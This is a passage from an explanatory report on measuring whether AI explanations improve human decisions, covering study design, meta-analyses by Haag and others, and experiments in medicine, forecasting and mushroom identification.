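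If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 17.1 / d² people per group, where *d* is now the smallest standardised effect that matters. If that effect is 3 points, the test needs about 380 people per group, slightly more than it takes to detect a 3-point gain. Researchers have to set the limits at 3 points before they see the data, because otherwise they could widen them until their confidence interval fits inside.

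A buyer deciding whether an explanation is worth paying for needs only the first of the two tests. If it rules out a gain of 3 points, she doesn't need to know whether the true effect is zero or harmful. A hospital that already shows the explanation also needs the second test, because the explanation may be making decisions worse.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

A study of explanations can measure accuracy, confidence, trust, reliance, understanding and decision time. If researchers test five independent outcomes at the 5% level and the explanation affects none of them, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real outcomes are correlated, so the chance is somewhat lower, but still well above 5%.

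Researchers should choose one *primary outcome*, which here is the decision score. Calibration and reliance are secondary outcomes. To draw firm conclusions from several outcomes, researchers can divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests.

*Preregistration* means putting the plan in a public archive with a date stamp before collecting data. A useful plan names:

- the primary outcome and the exact formula for scoring it
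- the number of people and cases, and the rule for stopping
- the statistical model, including its random effects
- the smallest effect that matters
- the reasons for excluding a person, an answer or a case

The last item would have helped in the forecasting experiment where one question about Bitcoin changed which AI assistant looked better. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers will know that they did. Preregistration remains uncommon in this field. Haag counted a missing analysis plan as a possible source of bias, but he rated a study's overall risk as low if that was its only weakness, because many fields do not expect a plan. A low risk rating in his meta-analysis therefore doesn't mean the researchers chose their analysis in advance.

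Excluding participants after random assignment can reintroduce selection bias. Suppose that in each group 80 careful people get 72% of cases right and 20 hasty people get 62% right. Both groups average 70%, so the explanation has no effect. The researchers then exclude the hasty people in the explanation group because they spent less than five seconds on the explanations. The control group saw no explanations, so it keeps its hasty people, while the explanation group's average rises to 72%. With a standard deviation of 14.1 points, this false gain is a standardised difference of 0.14, larger than the average effect of explanations in the meta-analysis.

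Researchers can safely exclude people for something they did before assignment, such as failing a question in the introduction. Later checks are riskier, because the condition may affect who passes. In the main experiment with plates of food, Buçinca and colleagues excluded 11 of 113 people for wrong answers to questions like "What color is the sky?", some of which came after the task. This rule had nothing to do with explanations and probably did little harm, but the paper doesn't report exclusions by group.

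Researchers should describe their final methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends reporting the number of people in each group, the exact version of the statistical test, and how the researchers checked its assumptions.

### Comparing two effects

As with confidence and accuracy, one effect can be significant and another not, even when the two hardly differ. For example, an explanation's effect may be significant when the AI is right but not when it is wrong, just because the AI was wrong on fewer cases. The right test is of the difference between the two effects, which is β₃ in the mixed model.

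In Haag's meta-analysis, for another example, explained advice improved performance over no AI by 0.62 in studies with a low risk of bias, which was clearly significant, and by 0.37 in studies with some risk of bias, which was not (p = .06). The two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = .31), so it would be a mistake to conclude from their separate p-values that explained advice works only in well-run studies.

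Testing whether an explanation helps one group more than another takes many more participants than testing its overall effect. Suppose half of the participants are experts and half are novices. Each group's estimate then rests on half of the participants, and the difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. To detect a difference as large as the overall effect, the study needs four times as many participants. The hospital that wanted to detect a gain of 3 points would need about 1,400 people in each condition.

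## What controlled studies have found

Most experiments on explanations are too small to settle much alone, so it helps to combine them. In a *meta-analysis*, a researcher converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Haag's meta-analysis is the most useful here because he separated the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's advice.

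### The average effect

Haag's 27 articles report 33 studies in which separate groups of people made decisions that were either right or wrong, with different kinds of help. The effects in the table are standardised mean differences. The last three rows split the second comparison by *risk of bias*, a rating of how much flaws in a study's design or reporting could have distorted its result.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
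|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **Explained advice against prediction-only advice (7,706 people)** | **0.09** | **0.01 to 0.16** |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some risk of bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If accuracy scores in a study have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about 7 points and an effect of 0.09 is just over 1. The top of the interval around 0.09 is 0.16, or about 2 points, so a hospital that wants a gain of at least 3 points to justify the reading time should not expect it from an average explanation.

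Studies with a lower risk of bias found smaller effects. The most common flaws were that researchers didn't describe how they assigned people to groups, or excluded participants afterwards. The differences between the three levels of risk were statistically significant (p = .02), although only four studies had a high risk. Without those four, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = .06). For studies with some risk of bias, Haag reports a p-value of .02 but a confidence interval that includes zero. Those two figures can't both be right, so that result deserves little weight. The true average effect is probably between 0.05 and 0.09.

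A few explanations had effects far from the average, probably in both directions, while the rest are compatible with a small benefit of roughly the same size. Haag estimates that about half of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, but most of that real variation came from five of the 68 comparisons. When he removed them, the share due to real differences fell to 15% and the average effect hardly moved, from 0.09 to 0.10.

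The kind of explanation did not account for the differences. The effect was 0.11 for feature weights and related displays, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the first effect differs significantly from zero, but the three don't differ significantly from one another (p = .49), and the intervals for the other two are wide. These results are not a good reason to choose feature weights over the other kinds.

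Haag suggests that an explanation works when its form fits the mental steps of the task. For example, describing how a case would have to change to get a different AI output may help someone who is exploring how a system works, but not someone who has to classify cases quickly. This is plausible, and he cites individual experiments that fit it. But he didn't rate how well each explanation suited its task, so his data don't test the idea. Researchers who want to test it would have to rate the fit before seeing the results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an unsuccessful explanation was a bad fit.

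### What the average leaves out

Haag found 235 papers that tested a relevant kind of explanation on people and measured their performance, but he could use only 27. The table lists his reasons for rejecting the other 208.

| Reason | Papers |
|---|---|
| No control group, either without AI or with prediction-only advice | 82 |
| Each participant went through several conditions | 47 |
| No objective right-or-wrong score | 37 |
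| Explanations not shown during the decision | 19 |
| Participants guessed the AI's answer instead of making the decision | 15 |
| No standard deviation, even after Haag wrote to the researchers | 8 |

The first row shows a discouraging result, which is that more than a third of these papers measured how well people performed but had no control group. Leaving them out loses no evidence, because they can't show what an explanation adds. The same is true of the 15 papers that used a proxy task.

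Excluding within-subjects studies is a more serious limitation. Haag excluded them because participants carry over what they learn, but researchers often use this design when participants are scarce, so the exclusion is more likely to remove studies of experts. One example is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the eye-tracking study that found a gain of 2.8 points (p = .013). Going by its confidence intervals, that is about 0.25 on Haag's scale, well above his average. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. Including such studies might not raise the average, though, because carry-over can hide a benefit, and improvement from practice can be mistaken for one.

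The meta-analysis also leaves out decisions whose answer is a number, such as a price, a staffing level or a probability. It does not cover explanations that people study after a decision to do better on the next one. The only explanations it covers are feature weights, similar cases and counterfactuals, so it is poor evidence about the long written rationales of language models.

Haag averaged only accuracy, and he lists confidence, decision time and long-term learning among the outcomes he couldn't include. His figures show that explanations improve decisions very little on average, but they don't show whether explanations also make people overconfident. Readers still have to look to individual experiments for evidence on that.

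### Two other meta-analyses

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that people did better with explained advice than without AI, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone. According to Haag, it covered only nine articles and its estimate of the effect of explanations was about as small as his. An effect of 0.09 would rarely be significant with so few studies, so the two results don't conflict.

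*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (an effect size of 0.23).

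The combination of people and AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera's team, which used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for both.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
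| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, a person who knows birds can see when the AI has named the wrong one, but people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no basis for overruling the AI.

Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into working out which parts of a task people and AI should each do. That may be sensible, but this evidence for it is weak because their analysis compares conditions from experiments that also differed in task, participants and AI. The results varied enormously, so an effect as small as Haag's would be very hard to detect. Haag provides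 better evidence by comparing people who did and didn't see explanations alongside the same kind of advice, and he found a small effect.

### Whether people need feedback to benefit

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments tested explanations unfairly. To use an explanation well, people have to learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany wrong answers, and they can learn this only if they find out which answers were wrong. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed included conditions with such feedback.

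Berger and colleagues reanalysed the papers to see whether feedback mattered. The effects below compare people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so a positive number means the combination beat both.

| | Effect | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
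| **Difference** | **0.60** | **0 to 0.94** | |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. They add that the result is only a correlation, because none of the papers randomly varied whether participants got feedback.

There is further reason to doubt that feedback is enough to make explanations useful. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations. Two of those four, by Alufaisan's and Bansal's teams, compared AI advice that included an explanation with advice that gave only a prediction. Neither team found that explanations significantly improved accuracy.

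The combination may have done well in those papers for other reasons. On Bansal's law-school questions, for example, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each had a good chance of correcting the other's mistakes. Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the studies could explain the pattern, and the effect of feedback had the same direction each time. But four papers are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the other ways those papers differ from the rest.

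Berger and colleagues' idea still deserves a proper test, in which researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and give them enough cases to learn from. If the idea is right, explanations should improve accuracy more in the groups with feedback, and this difference should grow over the session.

### Written explanations of varying persuasiveness

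Marusich and colleagues ran one of the best tests of language models' explanations, comparing three styles of GPT-4o's explanations with its predictions alone. They preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often, decide less accurately and judge their own answers less well.

Marusich and colleagues found no detectable change in accuracy or calibration, although they use "calibration" to mean how strongly confidence and accuracy rise together, which is closer to discrimination. Reliance rose with neutral explanations but seemed to fall back when the explanations became extremely persuasive, perhaps because readers found the most exaggerated ones hard to believe.

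With 80 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 between two groups. It therefore can't rule out a benefit as small as Haag's average, or a harm of the same size, but it makes large effects on accuracy unlikely for this kind of task.

The participants also got feedback after each of their 20 decisions, so they could have learned when the explanations were unreliable. But the groups with explanations did no better overall than the group without. Berger and colleagues' theory has to account for this result too, although 20 cases may be too few for much learning.

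Of the people who saw only the AI's predictions, 30% beat it, compared with 31% of those who also read neutral explanations and 23% and 24% in the two groups given persuasive ones. These differences could easily be due to chance. A person who decides only 20 cases may also beat the AI by luck, particularly if the AI did badly on those cases.

The task may explain part of the result. Participants saw a short list of facts about a student, such as weekly study time and absences, and GPT-4o's explanation drew on the same facts. They could check the explanation only against their own sense of which students pass. With the written rationales that helped people answer law-school questions, readers could test each argument against the text of the question.

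### Skin diagnosis by doctors and lay people

In an experiment that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, when the AI was wrong, its explanations misled lay people but not doctors. Nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level. Others also saw similar images, a heatmap, or a language model's explanation in plain words.

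MIT IMES reports that AI help of every kind made lay people more accurate, mostly by helping them recognise harmless moles. But they improved largely by deferring to the AI. They deferred most when a language model explained the answer, and found its explanations more convincing when these were vague or generic. They made more mistakes in the cases where doubt would have been useful, and were more confident in their wrong answers when they had the language model's help.

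The overall gain depended on the quality of the AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT that the model hurt performance more when it was wrong than it helped when it was right, and that "we were just able to train very good AI models for this setting". A company that adds the same kind of explanation to a less accurate app shouldn't expect the same benefit.

Doctors did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Of the explanations, the language model's raised their accuracy least. Xu thinks doctors resist wrong advice because they check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people may use it to form their opinion. According to Columbia DBMI, medical students followed wrong advice noticeably more often than experienced doctors. This fits the Chinese experiment in which explanations lowered medical students' accuracy when the AI was wrong.

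Lay people and doctors had different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of expertise. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had the harder job of listing the diseases that could explain a picture. An explanation may matter less when there are many possible answers, regardless of the reader's expertise. Comparing doctors with medical students is more informative because both groups had the same task.

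Doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis, especially when a language model's explanation came with it. Studies that ask for people's own answers first may therefore understate overreliance on products that show the AI's answer straight away.

In one proposed design, users give their own diagnosis first, and the AI then points out other possibilities. This would take more time on each case, so it needs testing against prediction-only advice like any other design.

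### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some experiments have found clear benefits. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) had 328 visitors to an Austrian media art festival walk through an artificial indoor forest and hunt for mushrooms in a tablet game. An AI identified each mushroom from a photograph, and the visitor decided whether it was edible or poisonous. Some visitors saw only the AI's answers, and others also saw visual explanations.

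The mushroom app's explanations improved people's decisions but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI or acceptance of it. Someone who evaluated the app only with a trust questionnaire would have missed the improvement. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, by contrast, trust rose and accuracy barely changed.

A larger mushroom experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared three kinds of explanation among 501 people. The explanations were a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, the most similar photographs available to the AI, and the names of visual concepts that parts of its network respond to. The similar photographs improved decisions most. That makes sense for mushrooms, because anyone can compare two photographs and notice that the caps don't match, while a heatmap shows which parts influenced the AI but not what those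 parts should look like.

Explanations have also helped experts. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two experiments in which people did tasks from their own jobs. One was in manufacturing, and in the other, radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays for signs of lung lesions. Both groups did better with explanations than with the AI's answer alone. In manufacturing, the median error rate was five times lower with explanations.

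The value of a fivefold reduction in errors depends on the starting error rate. Explanations that cut the rate from 10% to 2% prevent eight mistakes in every 100 cases, while a cut from 1% to 0.2% prevents fewer than one. Even the smaller reduction could be worthwhile in a factory that checks thousands of parts a day.

The mushroom pickers, the radiologists and the dermatologists in the eye-tracking study all had a picture of the case, so they could check the features or similar examples the AI pointed to. People answering the law-school questions could check the text in much the same way. This supports the view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. It also suggests why explanations of predictions about incomes and reoffending have helped so little, since a list of facts about a defendant can't show whether they will commit another crime.

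But being able to look at the picture isn't enough. The clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study had it too, as did the doctors in Xu's experiment, who did best without any explanation. They may already have noticed most of what the explanations showed. If so, an explanation needs to show people something they can check and would otherwise have missed.

Looking for what the successes have in common is also risky. Among 68 comparisons like Haag's, one or two would show a significant benefit by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The successes described here are too numerous and too large for chance to explain all of them, but the account of why they succeeded came after the results were known. To test it, researchers would have to predict which new experiments will find a benefit, using only the task and the explanation.

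### From the experiment to daily work

Nearly all the evidence on explanations comes from short sessions. Berger and colleagues recorded the study conditions behind the 370 results in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. These all came from laboratory or online experiments, and 332 came from studies with a single session. Participants typically made decisions on about 30 cases. Only 141 results are known to come from conditions with performance-based pay, and another 88 came from conditions with no incentive.

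A radiologist may see many cases in a morning and use the same AI system for years, so her behaviour could change in either direction. She may learn that the AI's explanations become vague when it is unsure, and catch more of its mistakes. Or she may find the explanations right so often that she stops reading them. Berger and colleagues examined three experiments with data on each decision and found that participants gradually learned to follow the AI when it was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This is encouraging, but learning to spot a good AI's rare mistakes is harder than learning to follow it.

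Xu's experiment shows that results from lay people do not automatically carry over to experts. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but their work suggests it is more useful to ask whether someone is better than the AI at a particular task than whether she is an expert. A general practitioner who is better than the AI at recognising eczema but worse at recognising rare tumours may use its explanations well for eczema and badly for tumours.

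This question becomes more pressing as AI systems improve. They will outperform their users on more tasks, and on such tasks people have tended to make the AI's answers worse. Any gain from an explanation would then come more from getting users to agree with the AI, because it would make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones may be harder to see.

Better models may also write better explanations, as ChatGPT-5 appears to have done on the law-school questions. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with those newer models wrote from the same instructions, and don't expect the newer explanations to change their results much. They based this on the texts and the models' accuracy, but didn't test the new explanations on people. Haag calls his results a snapshot because the explanations he studied will change.

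An organisation with enough users can avoid much of this guesswork by running the comparison in its own workplace. A hospital could randomly assign half of its radiologists to see explanations for several months, while the others see only the AI's answers, and score both groups once the diagnoses are confirmed. It should assign radiologists rather than individual scans, because seeing explanations for some scans could change how a radiologist reads the others. It should also compare the first weeks with the last, because a benefit that soon fades wouldn't justify keeping the explanations.
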